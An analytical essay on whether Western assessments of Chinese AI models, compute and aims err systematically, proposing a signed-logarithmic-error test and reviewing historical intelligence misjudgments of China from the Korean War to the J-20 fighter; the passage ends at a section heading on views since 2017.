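# Systematic biases in Western assessments of Chinese AI capabilities and safety attitudes

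## Who assesses Chinese AI, and what would count as bias?

Western governments, companies and researchers regularly publish judgments about how good Chinese AI models are, how much computing power supports them, and what the people building them want. These judgments are part of China-watching, the much older practice of assessing China from outside, often from partial sources. Officials use them when deciding, for example, which chips American firms may sell to China, so it matters whether the judgments err consistently in one direction.

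People who think Western assessments of Chinese AI go wrong disagree about whether they are too high or too low. In the 2023 interview *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, named overestimation as a consistent misconception. He traced part of it to July 2017, when a national plan made AI a strategic priority and many Western observers assumed that China already led. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) described the opposite mistake. The R1 model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, revealed a much narrower gap with the US than many had expected and unsettled a belief in some US circles that China can imitate but not innovate. Either account could be right about its own period, but neither rests on a count of how often forecasts came out too high or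 too low.

### The producers and what they estimate

Assessors of Chinese AI estimate model capability, compute, and the aims and risk attitudes of Chinese leaders and developers. Capability is what an AI system can do, and testers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Compute is the processing power available to train and run models. Evidence is best for capability, because Chinese companies release many of their strongest systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Outsiders cannot inspect chip stocks or intentions as directly.

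Government testers concentrate on capability. The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics. It estimated a capability lag of about eight months, meaning that the best US model had reached V4 Pro's level about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures, on tests it chose, implied a lag of about two months. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests Chinese models, sometimes jointly with CAISI. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered a new model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with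 28.5 for the strongest US models, though the testers ran only a small set of evaluations.

Intelligence agencies study the same questions with sources that outsiders cannot see, and they usually keep their findings secret. Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in October 2000 to report each year on the security implications of trade with China. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's AI supply chain, from chips to finished models. The same month that report came out, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models with a classified annex.

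Think tanks, research firms and academics cover a wider range of questions. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, bases its risk assessment on the premise that analysts should ask what Chinese systems can do in absolute terms and worry less about how far behind they are (CNAS 2026). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) argues that industry constraints and government policy have pushed Chinese developers toward different kinds of progress than American developers have made. Ding and his collaborators reviewed 26 language models from Chinese laboratories and found that equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 took one and a half to two years to appear.

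Commercial analysts sell estimates to investors and industry. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips amounting to more than 1.5 gigawatts of computing equipment have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the performance gap between Chinese and American models shrank from 9% in May 2026 to a record low of 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). AI companies publish scores for their own models and comment on their rivals. Journalists report these assessments to the public, and their framing varies considerably. In September, the headline of ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described China as closing the technology gap. Ten weeks later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed,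 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

The word "Western" covers analysts who disagree sharply with one another, including the Americans who make up most of the group. In August 2026, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research firm Rhodium Group, rated China and a group of advanced economies at parity in AI models, three months after CAISI had reported a lag of eight months. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. On China's aims, Chan (2026), a Brookings scholar, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work. The Homeland Security Committee read China's open-weight releases as a deliberate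 strategy to make the world dependent. These two claims about aims are compatible, but they point to different dangers.

### Chinese developers and export controls

CNAS counts seven leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are large internet companies that also build models, while the other four are younger firms that specialize in AI. Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, makes the GLM series. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in Beijing in 2019, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list its shares, at a value of $7 billion, according to CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. Huawei matters to all seven because it designs the Ascend chips, a domestic alternative to Nvidia's. The leading developer can change quickly, so an assessment of China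 based on a single company can be out of date within months. In November 2025 CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model, but by May 2026 DeepSeek's V4 Pro had taken its place.

Export controls are US and allied rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has expanded the American rules in steps since October 2022. The latest step, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with computing power above a threshold equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia,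 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access through third countries to get around the existing limits.

Export controls make Chinese compute harder to estimate. A Chinese laboratory may use lawfully bought Nvidia chips, smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, or Huawei chips, and each source leaves different evidence. Policy may also change again. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes Washington as undecided between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement.

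### Bias, noise and a test that separates them

Systematic bias means errors that lean the same way across many judgments. Noise is scatter among estimates of the same thing, with no consistent direction. An analyst who gives a wide range because the evidence is thin is showing honest uncertainty, which is neither bias nor noise. For example, Feith reports in a text for the Hudson Institute that the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated Huawei's 2026 output of AI chips as the equivalent of between 62,000 and 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips. Ranges like this are at fault only if outcomes fall outside them more often than the analyst's stated confidence allows. A careful forecaster will sometimes be far off, so bias can be established only from a record of many judgments, not from a single bad miss.

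The test for it takes one line of arithmetic. Divide each estimate by the outcome and take the natural logarithm:

signed error = ln(estimate ÷ outcome)

The result is zero for a perfect estimate, negative for one that is too low and positive for one that is too high. The logarithm makes halving and doubling count as equal and opposite errors (−0.69 and +0.69), whereas percentages would give −50% and +100%. The average of the signed errors over many cases measures bias, and their spread measures noise.

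Suppose the outcome is 100, and compare two invented groups of five forecasts.

| Forecasts | Signed errors | Average (bias) | Standard deviation (noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 50, 50, 60, 75 | −0.92, −0.69, −0.69, −0.51, −0.29 | −0.62 | 0.23 |
| 50, 70, 100, 140, 200 | −0.69, −0.36, 0.00, 0.34, 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.55 |

Every forecast in the top row is too low. An average of −0.62 converts back to a ratio of 0.54, so the typical forecast was a little over half the true figure. The errors in the bottom row are more scattered, but they fall on both sides of the outcome and cancel out. (The plain average of those five forecasts is 112, which would wrongly suggest a tendency to overestimate.) Before the outcome is known, an outsider can see only how closely the forecasters agree, so the biased forecasters in the top row, who agree more closely, would look more reliable.

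Five forecasters predicting the same outcome may all have relied on the same mistaken source, so their forecasts do not count as five independent cases, and the average has to run over many different outcomes. With scatter as wide as in the bottom row, the smallest bias that could be detected at the usual 95% confidence level is about a factor of two with five independent cases and about 12% with a hundred.

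Overestimating China's chip stock overrates China, but overestimating its capability lag underrates it, so anyone pooling the two must first reverse the sign of one set of errors. An average error of zero can also hide two opposite biases. If one camp of analysts always made the forecasts of 50 and 70 and another always made those of 140 and 200, "the West" as a whole would appear unbiased even though both camps were biased.

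Aims and attitudes have no natural units, so the formula does not apply to them directly. Analysts can still be scored on the probabilities they give to specific events, such as a named company publishing safety rules by a given date. If events they gave a 30% chance happen 60% of the time, their forecasts are biased toward probabilities that are too low.

### Why few people have run the test

Few forecasts about Chinese AI are specific enough to score. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported analysts' view that the model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks", but did not say by how much. According to Ahmed's headline, Chinese models "may" fall "up to" nine months behind, which is consistent with almost any lag of nine months or less.

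Many outcomes also stay secret. JPMorganChase's analysts point out that neither government, nor the companies under it, has much reason to disclose its progress or constraints, and that the true state of the competition rarely becomes public until some event forces it out. Researchers then have to check one estimate against another. CAISI's eight months and DeepSeek's implied two months differ by a factor of four, but this shows only that the estimates disagree, and nobody can call either one an error without a better measurement than both.

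Even when outcomes become public, hindsight distorts how people judge the forecasts. After R1, a low estimate of Chinese capability from 2023 looks careless, even if it was reasonable given the evidence available at the time. People also remember forecasts selectively. The Hoover Institution's *Decades of Being Wrong About China Should Teach Us Something* (2019) argues that American experts have been wrong about China more often than right, and supports this with a list of well-known errors, from the 1950s idea of a single communist bloc to the hope that trade would liberalize the country. The claim may be true, but the essay does not count the forecasts that came out right, so its list cannot show how often experts were wrong.

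### Suspected patterns and causes

Critics of China-watching often name two patterns of error. One is mirror-imaging, the assumption that another country reasons, plans or builds as one's own would. An American who assumed that Chinese laboratories are racing to AGI because American ones are would be mirror-imaging, and Chan's testimony would directly challenge that assumption. The Hoover essay blames a related habit, fitting China into patterns drawn from other countries. Mirror-imaging can make China look either more ambitious or less inventive than it is.

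Threat inflation means stating a danger as greater than the evidence supports. It has a direction, but the signed-error test alone cannot establish it, because a warning must be judged against the evidence available at the time, and an inflated one may still come true by luck.

Critics suspect three causes of such patterns. One is positioning, meaning where an analyst stands and whom they write for. CAISI is a clear case. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) instructed it to publish, as appropriate, evaluations of Chinese frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* (the body's new name, which uses the administration's term for AI) describes its mandate as including assessing "adversary" systems and securing US dominance of international standards. This does not make its measurements wrong. CAISI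 fixed its set of benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results, which limits how far its position could affect its findings.

Access means the people, places, documents and machines an analyst can observe. Incentives are what an analyst, or their employer, stands to gain or lose from a particular answer. JPMorganChase's report notes that leading American AI firms have told Washington that export restrictions cut into the revenue they need to stay at the frontier. A chip seller with that interest gains if officials believe that China will catch up whatever the rules are. A supporter of the controls may gain from the claim that they work and China is far behind, or from the claim that China is dangerously close. Knowing an analyst's incentive is therefore not enough to predict which way an estimate will lean, or to show that the estimate is wrong.

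The causes can reinforce one another, as when an assessor's position reduces its access. In July 2026 a USCC delegation visited China for the first time in seven years, and its vice chair, Mike Kuiken, complained that it had failed to get many of the meetings it sought. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (Guancha [观察者网], 2026), a Chinese article hostile to the commission, quoted the China technology scholar Denis Simon on the reason. According to Simon, Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policy, not a neutral fact-finder, and sees risk and little benefit in letting technology executives talk to it frankly.

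Comparing assessments can help separate the causes of error. If the cause is poor access, errors should be smaller for open-weight models, which anyone can test, than for chip stockpiles. If it is incentives, analysts with the same evidence should reach different conclusions depending on what they stand to gain. If it is positioning, analysts who write for different readers should reach different conclusions even when they have the same evidence and financial interests.

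## What did earlier assessments of China get wrong, and in which direction?

The causes of error are easier to trace when the outcome is known. Western analysts have estimated China's strength and intentions since the Communists took power in 1949, and the US government has declassified many of their judgments. Below, a judgment underrates China if it put Chinese power, progress or resolve too low, and overrates China if it put them too high.

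### Korea in 1950

In early October 1950, as UN forces advanced into North Korea, President Truman asked for estimates of the dangers in the Far East. The CIA's *Critical Situations in the Far East* (1950), dated October 12, concluded that Chinese ground forces could intervene effectively, though not necessarily decisively. It called full-scale intervention "not probable in 1950" unless Moscow had decided on global war, and predicted that Beijing would keep helping North Korea covertly. The intelligence staffs of the State Department, Army, Navy and Air Force agreed.

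The analysts knew that Chinese troops were moving into Manchuria and that Zhou Enlai, China's premier, had issued warnings. They did not find this convincing evidence that China would enter the war, so they weighed its motives. Intervening could win prestige, keep a Western-type democracy off China's border and protect electricity supplies along the Yalu River. But a war with the United States might bring down a regime barely a year old, and would be extremely damaging without Soviet air cover. The analysts also believed that the best time to intervene militarily had passed and that covert aid offered most of the same benefits at less risk.

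Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu one week later, on October 19. On October 28, after they had fought South Korean units, the CIA (1950) still could not confirm that organized, independent Chinese forces were in Korea. By the end of November, Chinese forces were driving the UN armies back.

American officials had received many reports and verbal warnings that China might intervene, according to Ovodenko (2007) in *Security Studies*, so the error came from how they interpreted the information, not from a lack of it. When the CIA (1950) reviewed one of Zhou's speeches that month, it discounted his threats partly because he had made similar remarks many times before. Discounting repeated threats is reasonable in most cases, but it fails when a threat is serious.

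The list of motives also reflected mirror-imaging, since the analysts weighed the costs of war much as Washington would have. And by making the forecast depend on a Soviet decision, they treated Beijing's choice as Moscow's. Records that emerged after the Cold War show how differently China's leaders reasoned. Mao suspended the order to cross on October 12, the date of the CIA's estimate, because Stalin would not promise air cover at the start. The next day China's leaders decided to go in anyway. The obstacle the CIA had identified was real, but it did not stop them. Even a spy in Mao's office on October 12 might have sent home the same wrong forecast.

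CIA veterans still disagree about how harshly to judge the analysts. Rose (2001) grouped the case with the failure to foresee North Korea's invasion that June in *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950*. Patton (2002) replied in *A Personal Perspective* that this was unbalanced and unjust to the analysts of the time, including those who had reached the wrong conclusions. A CIA historian quoted by LAist defended the agency more narrowly, saying it was giving strategic guidance, not tactical warning. That excuses the agency for missing the date of the crossing, but the October 12 judgment was about strategy.

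The same paper also contained correct forecasts, which people seldom mention. Its analysts thought that China would not invade Taiwan or Indochina in 1950 and would very probably increase its aid to the Communist forces in Vietnam.

### The Sino-Soviet split

The assumption that Moscow made Beijing's decisions survived the Korean War, but some analysts, including the CIA officer Harold Ford, dropped it early. His later account, *Calling the Sino-Soviet Split*, reports that two CIA units monitoring foreign broadcasts and documents noticed differences between Soviet and Chinese propaganda as early as April 1952. A study the next year compared Chinese claims that Mao was an original Marxist theorist with the cool Soviet response, and suggested that any deterioration in relations might show up first in arguments over theory. In 1956 the agency set up a Sino-Soviet Studies Group, which followed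 the growing quarrels over China's communes and over how much risk to take against the West.

These analysts worked mostly from unclassified speeches and articles in which Moscow and Beijing criticized each other indirectly. Ford thought their main advantage was knowing the history. They knew that Russia had taken more than 500,000 square miles that China claimed, and that Stalin had given far more military help to the Nationalists than to Mao. Their opponents inside the CIA tended to be specialists in the Soviet Union and Communist theory. At a 1960 meeting, nine years before Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, one group of these opponents argued that conflicts between Communist states were by definition "non-antagonistic", and that anyone who saw a clash of national interests had a 19th-century mind.

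Official estimates were slow to recognize the Sino-Soviet split. In 1957 the intelligence agencies jointly called it "highly unlikely" that either country would let its differences damage the alliance, and in 1959 they saw no feasible alternative to it for either one. They reversed themselves only in December 1960, after Moscow had abruptly withdrawn its experts from China and Western services had obtained copies of the two parties' angry letters. Academics had also doubted that the alliance would break. ChinaTalk's *Heretics in the CIA* quotes the scholar Allen Whiting, who concluded in 1955 that Chinese complaints about Soviet aid came from people too far from power to threaten the alliance.

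Policymakers took even longer to recognize the Sino-Soviet split. President Eisenhower told Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader, in 1960 that none of the world leaders he had spoken to saw a split coming. In 1963, CIA director John McCone still did not expect a final break.

Ford took part in this argument and his side prevailed, but the dates and quotations from documents in his account support him. They also show that a correct judgment can exist inside an agency for years without reaching its official estimates. Ford describes senior officers weakening drafts, and one analyst who would not recant received a poor performance report and left the office.

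### The Great Leap famine

Between 1959 and 1961 China suffered what was probably the deadliest famine in history. Mao's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, moved farmers into huge communes and diverted many of them into making steel. Local officials reported harvests that did not exist, and the state took grain based on those reports. Demographers' estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to more than 40 million. A 1984 article by Basil Ashton and colleagues put it at 30 million.

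Few outsiders recognized the famine at the time. The American journalist Edgar Snow, who had known Mao since the 1930s, toured China in 1960 and wrote in *The Other Side of the River* that he had looked for starving people and found none. Official statistics misled observers abroad. The government first claimed a grain harvest of 375 million tons for 1958 and later cut this to 250 million. Historians now put it at about 200 million. Anyone who believed the first claim made a signed error of ln(375 ÷ 200), or +0.63.

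American intelligence distrusted China's official figures but still underestimated the scale of the famine. A special estimate from April 1961 described the worst economic difficulties since the Communists took power and bare subsistence diets in some provinces, but judged that widespread famine did not appear to be at hand. The death rate had peaked the year before, so most of the victims were probably already dead.

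Joseph Alsop, an American newspaper columnist, was an early exception. In "On China's Descending Spiral", published in *The China Quarterly* in 1962, he argued that hunger was widespread and would keep getting worse, because underfed people could do less work and so grew less food. He was right that hunger was widespread but wrong that it would keep getting worse. Beijing retreated from the communes and bought grain abroad, and harvests started to recover that same year. Alsop was a longtime supporter of Chiang Kai-shek, which may have made him readier both to believe the refugees whose accounts other China-watchers discounted and to expect a continuing decline.

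### The first nuclear test

The 1964 error is the best documented of these cases because the analysts set out their reasoning step by step. A bomb needs fissile material, which a country can get in two ways. It can use a reactor to turn uranium into plutonium, which chemists then separate from the spent fuel, or it can enrich uranium, raising the share of the isotope U-235 until a bomb will work. Gaseous diffusion enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through a long series of porous barriers. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had all begun with a plutonium test, and Washington expected China to do the same.

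The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion*, dated August 26, 1964, drew on conflicting evidence. Satellite photographs from earlier that month showed a 325-foot tower and bunkers at Lop Nor, in Xinjiang, and the site looked as if it could be ready in about two months. But the only Chinese reactor analysts had found that could make plutonium was a small one at Baotou, which they thought had started no earlier than late 1963. They allowed at least 18 months from start-up to a finished device, so they estimated that a test could not happen before mid-1965.

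The analysts admitted that it made little sense to prepare a test site without a device nearly ready. They attributed the mismatch to uneven progress elsewhere in China's weapons programs and to the remoteness of Lop Nor, which might call for an early start. They thought a second, hidden reactor was unlikely, although their photographs covered only about half of the places where one might be. A gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou looked incomplete. On balance, they wrote, the test would come "sometime after the end of 1964", though they could not be very confident.

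China exploded its first nuclear device on October 16, 1964. According to *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr 2014), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, the Air Force analyzed debris from the explosion and found, to the surprise of officials, that the fuel was highly enriched uranium. The Lanzhou plant had been producing it since late 1963, but two weeks after the test State Department analysts were still puzzled, because they did not believe the plant had run long enough. The Defense Intelligence Agency identified Lanzhou as the source in late November.

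The calculation about Baotou was a reasonable estimate of how soon China could have plutonium, but analysts mistakenly treated it as a limit on how soon China could have a bomb. Good new evidence had strengthened this mistake. The CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963) used new photographs to conclude that China's program was more ambitious than analysts had thought. The photographs had also revealed the Baotou reactor, which led analysts to base their forecasts on plutonium.

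The official estimate was wrong, but others in Washington did better, and the government was ready for China's first nuclear test. In a December 1962 draft estimate, most agencies put the test some years after 1963, but the Air Force dissented and predicted 1963 or 1964. In September 1964 the Soviet ambassador said that China could test at almost any time. Allen Whiting, who had been wrong about the Sino-Soviet alliance in 1955 and was now at the State Department, confidently expected a test soon. On September 29 Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced that an explosion might occur in the near future.

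China tested a nuclear weapon sooner than expected, but one Pentagon office overestimated the consequences. Its paper, written nine days before the test, projected that by 1980 planners might have to consider 100 million American deaths in any serious conflict with China. Analysts at the State Department and at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked for the Air Force, were closer in expecting a nuclear-armed China to remain cautious. China kept a small force for deterrence, and in 2000 it had about 20 missiles that could reach the United States, compared with nearly 600 on the American side.

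### Missiles that came late, and missiles nobody saw

Forecasts of China's intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), by contrast, overestimated how quickly China would progress. In August 1967, US intelligence agencies estimated that China could have an ICBM ready to deploy in the early 1970s, and conceivably by 1970 or 1971. The estimate appears in a file of declassified papers that opens with the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1967). China's first ICBM became operational in 1981, according to *The Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program* (Burr, 2000).

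The expected date of China's first ICBMs moved back as the years passed. In the CIA's *Communist China's ICBM and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missile Programs* (1968), analysts thought early 1972 was possible but two or three years later was more likely. They assumed at least three years between the first flight test and the first few deployed missiles, because Soviet and American ICBMs had taken about that long. The CIA also cautioned that China had few trained people and few advanced factories, and that buying or copying foreign technology would not make up for this. Nautilus Institute's *1974 CINCPAC China Assessment*, drawn from US Pacific Command records, reports that by 1974 the command did not expect a full-range missile before 1977.

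Part of the explanation is that China chose to slow down. The CIA's *China's Strategic Attack Programs* (1974) offered several probable reasons. Beijing had shifted money toward agriculture and basic industry, and the military had lost influence after the fall of defense minister Lin Biao in 1971. Relations with Washington had improved, and China already had enough nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet attack. The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against his opponents in the Party, had also disrupted research. The 1967 estimate had warned that disorder could delay the weapons programs. But its dates described how fast China could go if it kept up the effort, and such dates are easy to read as predictions.

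During the same years American intelligence missed the deployment of the Dong Feng-2, a medium-range missile that could reach Japan. It entered service in the autumn of 1966, but in the August 1967 estimate analysts expected China to begin deploying a missile of this class within about six months. In May 1968 State Department analysts tried to explain why the deployment was late, and in 1972 the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that China had apparently never meant to deploy the Dong Feng-2 in 1966. Satellites could photograph a test range fairly easily, but China could move this missile by truck and hide it.

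Warhead estimates were also too high. In 1972 the Pacific Command thought China might have 300 to 550 warheads by mid-1973. Nautilus Institute's *1972 CINCPAC China Assessment* puts this at two to four times the authoritative unofficial estimates made in 1996.

Which of these errors was bigger depends on the yardstick. The August 1964 estimate was wrong by at least eleven weeks and the ICBM forecast by about a decade. But the signed-error formula compares the forecast wait with the actual wait. In 1964 the analysts expected at least 127 days and China took 51, so the error was at least ln(127 ÷ 51), or +0.91. In 1967 they expected roughly five years and China took 14, which gives ln(5 ÷ 14), or −1.03. Relative to how far ahead the analysts were looking, these were errors of similar size in opposite directions. (A positive error here means that analysts expected too long a wait, and so underrated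 China.)

### Stealth fighters

In July 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates defended his decision to stop buying the F-22 stealth fighter in a speech in Chicago. According to the text in Inside Defense, a trade publication, he said that China was projected to have no fifth-generation aircraft (stealthy fighters with advanced sensors and engines) by 2020 and only a handful by 2025. The United States would have nearly 1,100 in 2020 and about 1,700 in 2025.

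That November General He Weirong, deputy commander of China's air force, said publicly that he expected a Chinese stealth fighter to be in service between 2017 and 2019. The J-20 made its first flight on January 11, 2011, while Gates was visiting Beijing. On his way there, Gates had conceded that the aircraft might be further along than American intelligence had predicted, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gates Comments on Chinese J-20* reported. He told reporters that his earlier point had been about a "vast disparity" in numbers, which was part of what he had said, but he had also said that China would have no such aircraft.

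The J-20 prototype's flight did not by itself refute Gates's forecast, which was about aircraft in service. The J-20 entered service in 2017, and by 2025 outside analysts counted more than 200. The signed-error formula cannot score his forecast of zero for 2020, because the logarithm of zero has no finite value. Gates also overestimated the number of American aircraft. By the end of 2020, Lockheed Martin had delivered roughly 600 F-35s to US and foreign customers combined, and the US Air Force had fewer than 190 F-22s. Both errors made the American lead look larger, which supported his argument that the country could safely stop buying F-22s. That does not show that he shaded the numbers, since he attributed the Chinese figure to a projection.

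The correction was quick. Six days after the flight, Collins and Erickson (2011) reported in *China's New Project 718/J-20 Fighter* that US intelligence now expected the J-20 to become operational around 2018. They thought it might come sooner. They identified engines as the main obstacle and suggested that China might field the aircraft with older ones, which it did. The flight had been unusually easy to watch. Onlookers filmed the prototype from outside the airfield, and Collins and Erickson noted that the authorities could easily have stopped them.

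Outsiders had more trouble interpreting the politics of the flight. The Los Angeles Times' *Military tests China stealth fighter without telling leaders* (2011) reported that the military had apparently not told China's civilian leaders about the flight, and presented this as a reason to doubt their control over the armed forces. Collins and Erickson thought President Hu Jintao must have known a flight was near and was probably unaware only of the exact day. They cited reports that Xi Jinping, then Hu's expected successor, had sat in the cockpit the day before.

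Days before the flight, Vice Admiral David Dorsett, a senior US Navy intelligence officer, told reporters that the navy had been "pretty consistent in underestimating" how soon Chinese weapons would enter service. Dorsett had seen the classified estimates and was describing a systematic bias. But he was speaking of the previous several years and did not say how many estimates had been wrong.

### Predictions of collapse and of liberalization

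People have predicted the collapse of Communist rule in China for nearly as long as it has existed. In July 1967, after local leaders in Wuhan defied Beijing, Alfred Jenkins of the National Security Council staff wrote that if the government could not restore control there, it might be the beginning of the end for Mao and Lin Biao. A month later a colleague told President Johnson that there was much speculation about a return to the warlords of the 1920s. Ed Rice, the American consul general in Hong Kong, objected that most regional commanders did not come from the regions they commanded, that they saw the army as a national institution, and that they depended on national industry for supplies. Rice was right, and Mao ruled until his death in 1976.

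Gordon Chang, an American lawyer who had worked in China, made the best-known modern prediction of China's collapse. In *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001), he gave the People's Republic five years, perhaps ten. He expected insolvent state banks and unprofitable state firms to bring it down once World Trade Organization (WTO) membership exposed the country to foreign competition. In December 2011 he wrote in *Foreign Policy* that he had been wrong by a year and that the Party would fall in 2012. The bad loans were real, but the collapse did not happen. Beijing put new money into the banks and moved the worst debts elsewhere, while the economy grew about fivefold in dollar terms between 2001 and 2011.

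Those who hoped that trade would liberalize China usually did not give a date. In March 2000 President Clinton argued that by joining the WTO China would import economic freedom along with American goods, and he compared the Party's efforts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall. Clinton and Gordon Chang, who wrote *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001), both expected WTO membership to loosen the Party's grip, but Clinton thought this would lead to liberalization and Chang thought it would lead to collapse.

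The most influential criticism of this thinking was "The China Reckoning", a 2018 *Foreign Affairs* article by Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who had both worked on Asia policy in the Obama administration. They argued that Washington had put too much faith in its power to shape China's course. Trade and diplomacy had not opened up China's politics, and economic reform had stalled. American military power had not stopped Beijing from pressing its claims in the region, and joining international institutions had not made China a supporter of the US-led order. They blamed people across the political spectrum. The record supports them on domestic politics: Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights, has classed China as "Not Free" every year since the country joined the WTO, and in 2018 the Chinese legislature abolished presidential term limits.

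Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, replied in *The Washington Quarterly* in 2019 that the critics had misdescribed the purpose of engagement. He argued that successive US administrations mainly wanted China to take part in international institutions and cooperate on particular problems, rather than to become a democracy. By that standard, engagement may have had some success. China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, although it is hard to say how much of this was due to American policy.

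Clinton's speech partly supports both sides. He promoted WTO membership partly for its political effects, but he also said that it would not create a free society overnight, only move China in the right direction over time. Campbell and Ratner seem right about what politicians led the public to expect, while Johnston's evidence bears on what officials were trying to obtain. A policy can achieve some of its aims even if the predictions used to promote it turn out badly wrong. These predictions had no deadline, so nobody can measure how large the error was.

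### Which way the errors ran

The table leaves out the correct forecasts and sets the main errors side by side.

| Judgment | What happened | Direction | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950: China will probably not enter the Korean War this year | Troops crossed a week later | Underrated | Mirror-imaging; belief that Moscow decided |
| 1957–1960: the alliance with Moscow will hold | Open split by 1963 | Overrated unity | Communism seen as a single bloc |
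| 1961: no widespread famine is at hand | About 30 million deaths, most of them already past | Overrated | Little access; false statistics |
| August 1964: first nuclear test after the end of the year | Test on October 16 | Underrated | Assumption that China would use plutonium |
| October 1964: 100 million American lives at risk by 1980 | Small force for deterrence | Overrated | Assumption of rapid growth |
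| 1967: ICBM in the early 1970s | Operational in 1981 | Overrated | Assumption of steady effort |
| 1967–1972: Dong Feng-2 not yet deployed | In service from 1966 | Underrated | Mobile missile, easy to hide |
| 2000: trade will loosen political control | Control tightened | Overrated change | Mirror-imaging |
| 2001: the Party will fall within ten years | Still in power | Underrated | Underestimate of the state's ability to absorb bad debt |
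| 2009: no stealth fighters by 2020 | In service in 2017 | Underrated | Extrapolation from slower years |

Two of the judgments, on the Soviet alliance and on liberalization, were about what kind of country China was, so they can't be classed as overrating or underrating its strength. Of the other eight, five underrated China and three overrated it. That split is no evidence of a bias in either direction, because one at least as uneven would occur about 73% of the time if both kinds of error were equally likely. With eight cases, every error would have to be in the same direction to reach the usual 95% confidence level.

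The errors share causes more clearly than they share a direction. Mirror-imaging made China look too cautious in 1950, when analysts assumed that its leaders feared war as much as American leaders did. In 1968 it helped make China's missile program look faster than it was, because analysts applied American and Soviet test schedules to a much poorer country. Poor access hid both a famine and a deployed missile. Analysts took the lack of evidence as a sign that nothing had happened, so China looked better fed and less well armed than it was. Incentives also pushed assessments both ways within the Pentagon. Its 1964 paper inflated a distant threat, and in 2009 the defense secretary played one down while defending a budget cut.

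Extrapolation may explain the timing of some errors. Analysts in the 1960s assumed that China's weapons programs would remain a priority, but politics slowed them down. By 2009, analysts seem to have assumed that China's slow aircraft industry would stay slow, just as its funding was increasing. If so, forecasters tend to overestimate China when its progress is about to slow and underestimate it when progress is about to speed up. This explanation is tentative, because it does not fit the test of October 1964 or the missile of 1966.

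Individual institutions may still have had their own biases. In 1962 the Air Force correctly predicted the date of the nuclear test. In October 1964 McCone worried that it was exaggerating again by describing a Chinese missile that could deliver a warhead as "imminent". China deployed one two years later, so whether this was an exaggeration depends on what "imminent" meant. An agency that always predicts early will be right whenever China moves quickly, so one correct prediction is weak evidence of good judgment.

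Like the Hoover Institution's list of well-known errors, this one can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it leaves out ordinary forecasts that came true, such as the CIA's 1950 judgments on Taiwan and Indochina. A list drawn from famous cases will also tend to contain too many examples of China being underrated, because a surprise attack or an unexpected bomb becomes a famous intelligence failure, while a missile that turns up ten years late mostly interests specialists. A fair count would need every estimate from a given period, but secrecy has made that difficult. In 2000, Burr complained that the CIA was still refusing to release its National Intelligence Estimates on Chinese nuclear forces, some of them from the mid-1960s.

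## How have Western views of Chinese AI swung since 2017?

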